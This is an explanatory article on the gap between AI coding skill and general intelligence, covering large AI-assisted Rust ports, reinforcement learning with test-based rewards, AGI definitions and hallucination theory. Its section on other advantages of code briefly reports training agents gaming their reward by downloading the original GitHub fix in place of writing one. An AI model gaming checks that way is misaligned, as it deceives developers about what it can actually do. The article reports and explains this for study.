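# The gap between software-engineering skill and human-level general intelligence in current AI systems

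## What is meant by the gap between coding skill and general intelligence

By late 2026, AI systems could finish programming projects that would have taken a team of engineers a year. The same systems did worse at work with vague instructions, at work whose results take months to judge, and in trades where little of the know-how is written down. The gap is the difference between these two levels of performance. People who study AI disagree about how wide it is, partly because they mean different things by general intelligence, and disagree more sharply about how soon it will close.

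### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and small memory mistakes kept causing crashes. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the move took 11 days. Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, wrote the code while Sumner supervised. Sumner's account is unusually detailed, but he has an interest in the result because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

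Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should map onto Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. He then ran a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. In the full run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes in it. The first attempt went wrong within minutes because copies working in the same folder ran version-control commands that shelved or wiped each other's changes, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Once every file had been translated, none of the code worked yet. In further loops, Claude fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform. The suite makes over a million individual checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one.

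The port cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, mostly from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool had been running on the Rust port since June.

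GitHub's project was larger and slower. Its Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding assistant. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of production Rust. No human read all of that code. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separate code submissions, while ordinary releases continued. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) relays Toub's own figures of about $120,000 for the AI and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, for work that would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls that true only in a narrow sense, since teammates reviewed the work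 and built the connections to other programming languages.

In both cases a working program already existed. Engineer's Codex points out that the old application serves as a specification for the new one, which suits AI well, although AI tends to miss the old application's hidden behaviour. A new product has no earlier program to match.

### How the systems work

The software behind both projects is a large language model, or model for short. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, sets most of these numbers. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more likely. This repeats across an enormous body of writing, including Wikipedia articles,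 news stories and computer programs. The Indian Express cautions that the internet holds only a small fraction of human knowledge, and comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. When a program decides the reward, by running a test suite or comparing an answer with the known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

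An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file editor and a command line, that works through many steps by itself. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so the agent keeps what it learns only as text in the current session. Researchers call this in-context learning. It differs from continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use.

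### Bounded tasks and documented domains

A bounded task, such as the Bun port, has a stated goal, comes with the materials it needs, and has a recognisable end point. A poorly documented domain is a field of work where most of the working knowledge is absent from any text that a model could have trained on or can look up. Both bounded and unbounded tasks occur in well-documented and poorly documented domains.

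| | Well-documented domain | Poorly documented domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded task** | Port a software library, with a public manual and a test suite, to another language | Repair a billing system so that last month's invoices come out right, when one employee carries the pricing rules in their head |
| **Open-ended work** | Decide what a new web application should do, build it, and keep it useful for years | Run that company's billing after the employee retires, and settle which old promises to customers still hold |

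The billing repair is a fully bounded task because the agent has the code, the customer records and a clear goal, and the employee can tell when the invoices are right. But those files don't include the reason one customer in the north pays sixty days late without a penalty. The repair may require changing only one line, but the agent can't identify that line through programming skill alone.

The web application is difficult for a different reason. Web development is one of the most written-about fields, but the manuals don't settle how an interface should feel or whether a certain function needs to exist, and Engineer's Codex observes that teams often find such answers by trial and error. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, described how people doing this kind of work often do not know what the problem is or whether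 it has a solution, and have to choose priorities and know when to give up.

Both axes are matters of degree. Even the Bun port involved some undocumented behaviour. The old program silently ignored a stray last byte in certain text files, but the first Rust version crashed on it. A test suite with a million checks had not covered this case.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent fails at the billing repair. It may have lacked knowledge, it may be unable to learn, or it may be unable to manage work unless somebody lays out the steps. People arguing about AI progress often conflate these explanations, although they lead to different predictions.

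If the gap is a lack of knowledge, then giving the agent a written copy of the pricing rules should bring it to roughly its usual standard within hours. Failures should cluster by subject, so a ten-minute question in an undocumented trade should go about as badly as a ten-day project in the same trade. The gap would close one domain at a time, as fast as people could collect the missing knowledge through interviews, manuals and recordings.

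If the missing ingredient is the ability to learn, the rule book helps only with the cases it covers. Suppose the agent worked beside the employee for a month, free to ask questions, make mistakes and receive corrections. A new hire would be better in the fourth week than in the first, but the agent would either not improve or lose the improvement when the session ended. Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes a similar complaint. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. On this view, more data improves performance in each domain in turn without making the next domain any easier to learn.

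If the claim about open-ended work is right, documentation should matter little. An agent should struggle with the new web application, even though the field is one of the best documented, and should do well almost anywhere once a person has divided the job into small pieces with a test for each. The Bun port is consistent with this. Sumner decided to translate everything at once instead of in stages, preferred a faithful copy to elegant Rust, and spent much of the 11 days reading output and changing the instructions when something looked wrong. The port doesn't settle much, though, because nobody tried it without him.

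All three claims may be true together, and one kind of failure can look like another. If an agent sends a correct invoice that infuriates a customer, it may have poor judgement, or its training text may never have mentioned that this customer expects a phone call first. A single failure seldom reveals the cause. A better test is to change one condition at a time, by supplying the manual, allowing the month of practice or dividing the work, and see which change helps.

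### What counts as general intelligence

When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived or be imminent. Musser replied that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, but that by others the systems still lacked essential abilities.

The most formal of the older definitions comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a sum:

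$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment out of the set E of all computable ones, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. All environments count toward the score, but simple ones weigh more than complicated ones. No general procedure can calculate K, so the score cannot be computed exactly, and the formula defines intelligence without providing a way to measure it. Since nearly all of these environments would be new to the agent, it needs to learn from rewards as it receives them to score high. An AI system that programs superbly but cannot learn an unfamiliar game would still be far from a high score.

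Other definitions measure AI against people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI should match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Under this definition, a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, and the size of the gap depends on which abilities are included and how much weight each gets.

Companies have tended to prefer an economic test for AGI. According to Science News, the term first covered any task a person could do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When progress in robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. Each narrower definition made AGI easier to reach, even with no change in the machines. Under the economic test, software skill counts for a lot because programming is a large and well-paid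 part of computer work. Applying the billing clerk's unwritten rules also counts, but only for as much as somebody pays for it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes how broad a system's abilities are from how good they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them almost anything. Musser reports that, on this view, AGI arrived with the mastery of language. The remaining gap would then be in how well AI systems perform many tasks, not in their generality.

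The same agent can pass Agüera y Arcas's threshold, have uneven abilities when compared with humans, do some of the tasks on the economic list, and score poorly by Legg and Hutter's definition. Calling the gap small or large therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

### The dispute in *Nature*

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models are already AGI. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist David Danks.

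Their best argument is based on consistency. People cannot observe general intelligence in one another directly, so they infer it from behavior, without requiring perfection or mastery of every subject. Chen and colleagues apply the same practice to machines through three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the university. The lowest tier is adequate conversation; in a 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues judged that models had met the lower two tiers, and Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current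 LLMs do too." By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled enough famous open problems in mathematics to support a case for the top tier in that subject.

The comment also answers the usual objections by comparing models with people. It responds to the objection that models produce falsehoods by noting that people have false memories. In response to the objection that models have no bodies, it cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not considered less intelligent for it.

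Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered with a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version elsewhere, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on known tests is weak evidence of that, especially when companies train on material that resembles the tests.

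Their better argument is about inferring ability from behaviour. Quite different processes can produce the same output, and the difference may appear only when conditions change. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before, but hardly anyone takes this as proof of abstract thought. A closer case is a 2025 comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This result is more troubling than a low score would be for someone deciding whether to hand over a billing department.

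The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It rests largely on studies of workplace tasks from 2023 and on a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and neither is much evidence about agents that rewrite half a million lines of code. The complaint about tests applies only a little to Bun, which is a real program with real users. It applies because the port had to pass an existing test suite before it was merged, and the regressions were in what the suite had not covered.

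Much of the disagreement is about terminology. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same, and suggests that the question itself may be a bigger problem than their answer. The substantive disagreement is about whether broad success is evidence of a general ability. Chen and colleagues accept it as evidence in machines, as it is in people, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this inference is safe for a machine that succeeded in a different way.

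### Jagged intelligence

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how models do some things extremely well by human standards but fail catastrophically at others. It is not always obvious beforehand which tasks they will fail. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Job interviews are useful because of this correlation, since an engineer who can restructure a large program can presumably handle simple errands too.

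AI models can handle complex coding tasks and still get simple practical questions wrong. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. In a 2026 talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy called it "insane" that a model able to refactor a hundred-thousand-line codebase could still give the same sort of advice about a car wash.

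The AI researcher François Chollet thinks AI has many different skills but no general intelligence. Its uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses changes over time, though. Programming is now one of its strongest areas, but only a few years ago, according to The Indian Express, these systems were just starting to show the most rudimentary skill at it. The economist Alex Imas says in the same article that every major new release surprises people with how much it can do. Lists of things AI cannot do therefore go out of date quickly, and they do little to explain why AI was weak at those things. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* attributes the unevenness to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works on tasks whose results a program can check. Capability rises sharply on and around those tasks.

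## Why AI learns software engineering well: results that can be checked automatically

### One coding task in training

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. For example, one request for Django, a Python framework for building websites, was to raise an error whenever somebody supplied the wrong type of value for an optional argument called `real_apps`. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent got this slightly wrong. Its patch checked the type only when `real_apps` counted as true, and Python counts an empty list as false, so the patch accepted an empty list. Changing the condition to `if real_apps is not None` fixed the problem. The request comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that developers use to evaluate models, but training tasks have the same form.

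The prompt consists of the request and a copy of the code from before the fix. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and its edits make up a patch. It never sees the tests that decide its reward. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training models, the training software copies the tests into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished. It then gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass only when the change is right. For Django, such a test would supply an empty list and expect an error. The other tests already passed on the old code and check whether the agent has broken something.

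The agent tries the same task several times, and its attempts differ because a model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that two attempts out of eight use the correct condition. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, compare the reward *r* of each attempt with the average reward of the others:

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_i$$

Each successful attempt scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failed one scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Updating the model's parameters then makes the text of each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to its score. Nobody has to explain the point about empty lists. The same procedure then runs on many thousands more tasks.

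An all-or-nothing reward is a crude training signal. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If an attempt succeeds, its unnecessary steps get as much credit as the line that fixed the bug. When Xu and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for the share of tests it passed, the model's performance collapsed. Most tests in a typical suite check that existing behaviour still works, so an agent that changes nothing already gets most of the reward. The all-or-nothing reward raised a small open model from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues got it to 38.3% by giving more weight to tests that few attempts passed and by crediting useful edits along the way.

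### Other advantages of code

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many tasks with reliable tests, and programmers have been producing the raw material for decades. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba took proposed changes from the code-hosting site GitHub and split each into the faulty code, the fix and the accompanying tests. The team also planted bugs in working programs, keeping only those that made existing tests fail and whose removal made the tests pass again. This produced about 800,000 tasks without anyone having to write the questions or answers.

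The same public archive supplies the text for earlier training. The Qwen team used about 600 billion tokens (fragments of words or code) from whole repositories, and covered 370 programming languages. The material included proposed changes and code reviews as well as finished programs. Together these record what a programmer wanted, what they changed and what a colleague thought of it, and few trades leave such a record for a model to train on.

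Running code also takes few resources. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its own coding model in copies of full development environments. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each of its computing clusters manages hundreds of thousands of these environments and can start more than 500 per second. The software can also save an environment mid-attempt, including its memory, and make several copies that continue from that point. A bad edit wastes a little computing time but can be discarded, unlike a wrong invoice sent to a real customer.

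Error messages help because they are exact. In the Bun port, compiler errors gave Claude a long list of specific faults to fix. When a sales pitch fails, the seller seldom learns exactly which part went wrong.

The training is still hard to set up. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that carelessly built environments may silently fail to run the intended tests. Agents also learn unintended ways to earn the reward. Late in the Qwen team's training, agents found ways to download the original fix from GitHub instead of writing one, even though the team had removed the obvious links to it. After the team blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a download tool, the model kept improving. Its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team took as a sign that it was learning to handle longer work.

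### Karpathy's claim about verification

Generalizing from these advantages, Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that neural networks automate what people can verify, whereas conventional software automates what people can specify. In the 1980s, the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job was whether somebody could write down its rules, as with bookkeeping. Now it is whether an AI system can practise the job. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts efficiently, and rewards each one automatically. Without these conditions, a model has to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other areas.

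The AI researcher Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He adds to Karpathy's conditions that people must agree on what a good answer is and that the check must track quality closely. He also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading a program for mistakes is slow, but once a good set of tests exists, checking any new version takes seconds. Preparation would help little with a new diet, since finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

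The Qwen team's results fit this pattern fairly well. The coding model scored 83% on a 2025 mathematics contest, another subject with checkable answers, while the general model from the same family scored 70%. Their scores on broad tests of knowledge were nearly the same. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy uses the same contrast to explain why people disagree about AI. He says that people who use the best models for programming have seen enormous progress, while those who ask a free chatbot everyday questions have not.

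Passing the tests is not quite the same as doing the job well. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the automatic grading on SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain software projects. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that these maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit, because better prompting or human feedback might fix many of the rejected patches. But tests mainly measure whether code works, and programmers also want it to be secure, fast and readable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, concludes that such competing aims are hard to reduce to a single score. Cursor tried to cover some of these aims with extra rewards for coding style and communication.

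### Checking helps twice

Karpathy and Wei mostly discuss training. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering), published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that easy checking also helps when the agent is at work. An agent can write tests for its own project, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. It will get confused and make bad decisions, but most of its mistakes will show up as failed tests before they do lasting harm.

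Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks by who can check them. He gives no examples for the three levels, so the examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Level | Can developers check results in training? | Can the agent check its own work? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy and cheap to verify | Yes | Yes | Rebuild a program when the original is available for comparison |
| 2. Verifiable only by the developers | Yes | Not easily | Repair a company's billing when the developers have the correct invoices and the agent doesn't |
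| 3. Hard to verify | Not easily | Not easily | Choose a product that customers will still want in five years |

He thinks performance drops much more between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. If so, losing the ability to check its own work hurts an agent more than losing the training does. He reasons that agents have somewhat poor judgement and often fail to recognise their own mistakes. On a level 1 task they can make up for this by trying again, but on a level 2 task even a well-trained agent has to get most things right without knowing whether it has.

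This ranking is an impression, and Greenblatt offers no measurements for it. The closest experiment is by Tao and colleagues, who kept one repair agent fixed and changed only the tests available to it. The agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without these tests, 57.3% with tests written by the same underlying model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model. So poor tests are worse than none. But training the repair agent further, without any such tests, brought it to 68.3%, a bigger gain than the stronger model's tests had given. On short repairs, then, training seems to matter at least as much as checking during the work. Greenblatt's ranking may still hold for projects that last weeks, where an agent has far more mistakes to recover from.

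Greenblatt separately distinguishes tasks by how much they need new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. A lot of software is a long list of things to get done, which an agent can work through one by one. Programs that depend on clever algorithms or coordinate many computers at once are harder to build by gradual improvement. When Greenblatt had agents work on an AI research problem that was easy to check but already well optimised, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of the time on small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue.

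### Two very large projects

The agents did much better on two software projects that Greenblatt thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. Working almost alone, inside a program he had written to organise them, they completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features. In the other they were on course to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Code quality was low in both. By his estimates, the agents completed somewhere between less than 1% of a project and a third of it.

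Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure it. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities, ask them to tidy the code and push them to continue when they stopped too early. He thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped considerably, because many of the agents' mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

From this and similar evidence, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, were about 20 times longer on easily checked software that needs few new ideas than on METR's test suite. He had previously expected a factor of 4, and thought that more than 100 was plausible. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was using, as about 12 hours, but cautions that the suite contains few very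 long tasks. Twenty times 12 hours is six working weeks, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range of a month to several years for such software tasks.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on these figures. Greenblatt chose not to disclose what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat the trials, inspect the code or dispute how long a human team would have needed. There were only two projects, and the person who built the system also judged its output.

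A public benchmark supports the general finding. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original without limit, read the documentation and use some of the tests. Epoch AI keeps back about a third of the tests, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising the expected outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the failed test involved a rarely used command. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. By July 2026, agents had rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and had passed more than 99% of the tests on four others (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

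The models had probably seen the original code of most of these programs during pretraining. Epoch AI found that agents succeeded on some programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on others that did, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for their success. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* adds that even failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests, as one would expect from agents that keep fixing failures until only a few difficult ones remain.

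### The arithmetic of recovering from errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a very simple model of a long task. An agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins everything, so its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. An agent that is right 99% of the time would rarely finish a task of 200 steps:

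$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

Now suppose that tests catch 95% of the mistakes and the agent repairs them. Only one step in 2,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the same task usually succeeds:

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.05)^{200} = 0.9995^{200} \approx 0.90$$

The task length that the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 1,386, about 20 times as many. The match with Greenblatt's estimate is a coincidence, because the 95% is an invented figure. If tests caught half of the mistakes, the agent would complete the 200 steps only 37% of the time.

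As the share of mistakes caught approaches 100%, the possible task length grows without limit. Greenblatt relies on this to argue that, past a certain point, each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened earlier, and that the tests miss mistakes at random. Neither assumption holds for real agents. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The models made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected, and the best current agents all work that way, so the failure of the first assumption may matter less than the failure of the second.

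The tests an agent writes for its own code are more worrying, because they may miss the mistakes it is most prone to. An agent that fails to handle empty lists in its code is likely to leave them out of its tests too, and the faulty code then passes. Tao and colleagues had a separate agent write the tests for this reason, though they acknowledge that both agents can still misread the request in the same way.

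Dependence between steps can also help the agent. If most mistakes fall in a few difficult projects, the agent completes more of the other projects without mistakes. Greenblatt notes that a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, rather than random failures on any one task. The arithmetic helps show why recovery matters, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular project will go.

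An agent doesn't always need tests to recover. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered just one move and supplied only the information needed for it. The software asked again and again until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

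$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises this to about 99%. The system did complete it without an error, and fairly small models were good enough. But Meyerson and colleagues knew beforehand exactly how to divide the puzzle into moves, which may have mattered as much as the voting.

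### Another explanation: the work divides easily

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a different reading of Greenblatt's results. The commenter imagines an unlimited supply of people who each work on a project for a short time and then leave, and asks how long each would need to stay for the project to get finished. For many of these tasks, a few days might be enough. Someone rebuilding a program could pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write that part and use the other tests to check that nothing else had broken. The next person could do the same without knowing much about the whole program.

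On this view, agents have learned to do a few days' work at a time on projects that happen to divide into pieces of about that size, rather than to carry out a year-long project. The commenter thinks this explains the longest tasks better than reinforcement learning does. It would also explain the low code quality, since a huge team of temporary workers would write code that was hard to maintain and make many mistakes where there were no tests. The Bun port looks rather like the work of such a team, with dozens of copies of Claude translating separate files.

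Another reply criticises one of Greenblatt's other examples, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. The critic says Claude's version covered only the easier parts of the job, copied some of the rest and was more than 100,000 times slower than a real one. If that is right, the slowness is the sort of weakness to expect when tests check whether the output is correct but not how long it takes.

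Greenblatt broadly agrees with the point about dividing the work, and says his own system mostly does this. He accepts that the horizon might be only a few days if one imagines each worker leaving after a short stay. But he still thinks the results matter, because an agent with a one-week horizon in this sense could accomplish a great deal if developers ran enough copies of it. Agents are also much quicker than people at picking up a complicated project from written notes, so they lose less time when one worker replaces another.

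The two explanations are hard to separate because software that is easy to check is often easy to divide as well. MirrorCode provides a little evidence against the idea that agents do only small pieces of work, since the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program before there are any pieces. But gotree has more than 40 commands, and once the basic structure exists, an agent can presumably build many of them one at a time. Greenblatt's AI research problem went badly even though it was easy to check, so easy checking isn't enough, but that problem also needed new ideas. A better test would be a program that needs no new ideas and has excellent tests, but whose parts depend on each other so closely that nobody could work on one without understanding the rest. The commenter would expect agents to do noticeably worse on it, even after more reinforcement learning.

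## Why poorly documented domains are hard: what training text leaves out

Tests can show that an invoice is wrong only if somebody knows what it should contain, and in the billing repair only one employee knew. Models learn mostly from text, so what they learn depends on what people have written down, how often they have written it, and whether the models' developers could obtain it.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

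Some knowledge is written down but private, such as a good manual that a company keeps on its internal network for its own programming framework. *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* (Gröpler, Klepke et al., 2025), a paper from the European project GENIUS, describes the usual remedies. The company can train a model further on its own documents, or it can use retrieval, in which software searches the documents for each request and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Both methods depend on the documents, which are often incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across design notes, bug reports and requirements.

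Other knowledge is public but rare. For example, the repair manual for a discontinued knitting machine might survive only as a scan on one hobbyist's website. A model may have trained on that page and still give the wrong needle spacing. Search is the natural remedy, since an agent that opens the manual doesn't have to remember it. Little-used programming languages are similar, although an agent can also learn them partly by trial and error.

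A third kind of missing knowledge is what people know but have never written down. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical company that had just built a central control room. The room displayed data from the whole plant, but it gave the company less control than expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems by noticing new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant, which they couldn't do from the control room. The remedies are to interview such people, record them at work, or install sensors for the cues they turn out to rely on. AI companies also pay experts to produce material that records this kind of knowledge.

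Finally, some knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether a new roof coating will crack after twenty winters, and somebody has to run an experiment or wait to find out, because no search or interview will reveal it. Mathematics is unusual because an AI system can discover something new by reasoning and check the proof immediately.

Knowledge can move from one category to another. If the billing employee types the pricing rules into the company's internal wiki, the rules become written but private, and a retrieval system can find them.

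### Why models learn rare facts badly

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Their explanation begins with the base model, which is a model after pretraining and before any further training. They consider questions with arbitrary answers, such as people's birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of examples in the training text. With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate then satisfies

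$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's confidence and the text it learned from. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could predict text better simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

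In Kalai and colleagues' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. To see what the smaller terms do, suppose that the text contains 100 million birthday statements. Every person has 364 wrong dates, so for a perfectly calibrated model the bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln(10^8)}{10^4} \approx 0.18$$

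With only a million statements, the guarantee falls to about 8%. This is a weaker guarantee, and it doesn't imply that the model would do better with less text.

Singletons help estimate how many facts the training text leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%, by an estimate Alan Turing devised. In the same way, many people mentioned only once imply many others whom the text never mentions. A calibrated base model imitates its training text, which usually gives a date, so it gives dates for the unmentioned people too and is right about once in 365 attempts. The errors the theorem describes therefore come from facts the text left out. A real model may also get a fact wrong if it appeared only once in training, since a single mention changes the model's parameters only slightly.

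Several of the assumptions make the model's task easier: the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one possible wording, and people ask about the same things the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more mistakes where these assumptions fail.

The assumption that answers are arbitrary has the opposite effect. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala contrasted arbitrary facts with facts that follow from rules. Much of programming follows from rules, since a model can often work out the purpose of a function it has never seen from the surrounding code. The northern customer's payment terms are arbitrary. Many real facts fall in between, and *Innovation* (2026) describes a form of the earlier theorem in which some unseen statements may be more plausible than others, within a fixed limit.

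The bound also stops applying once later training makes the model less calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

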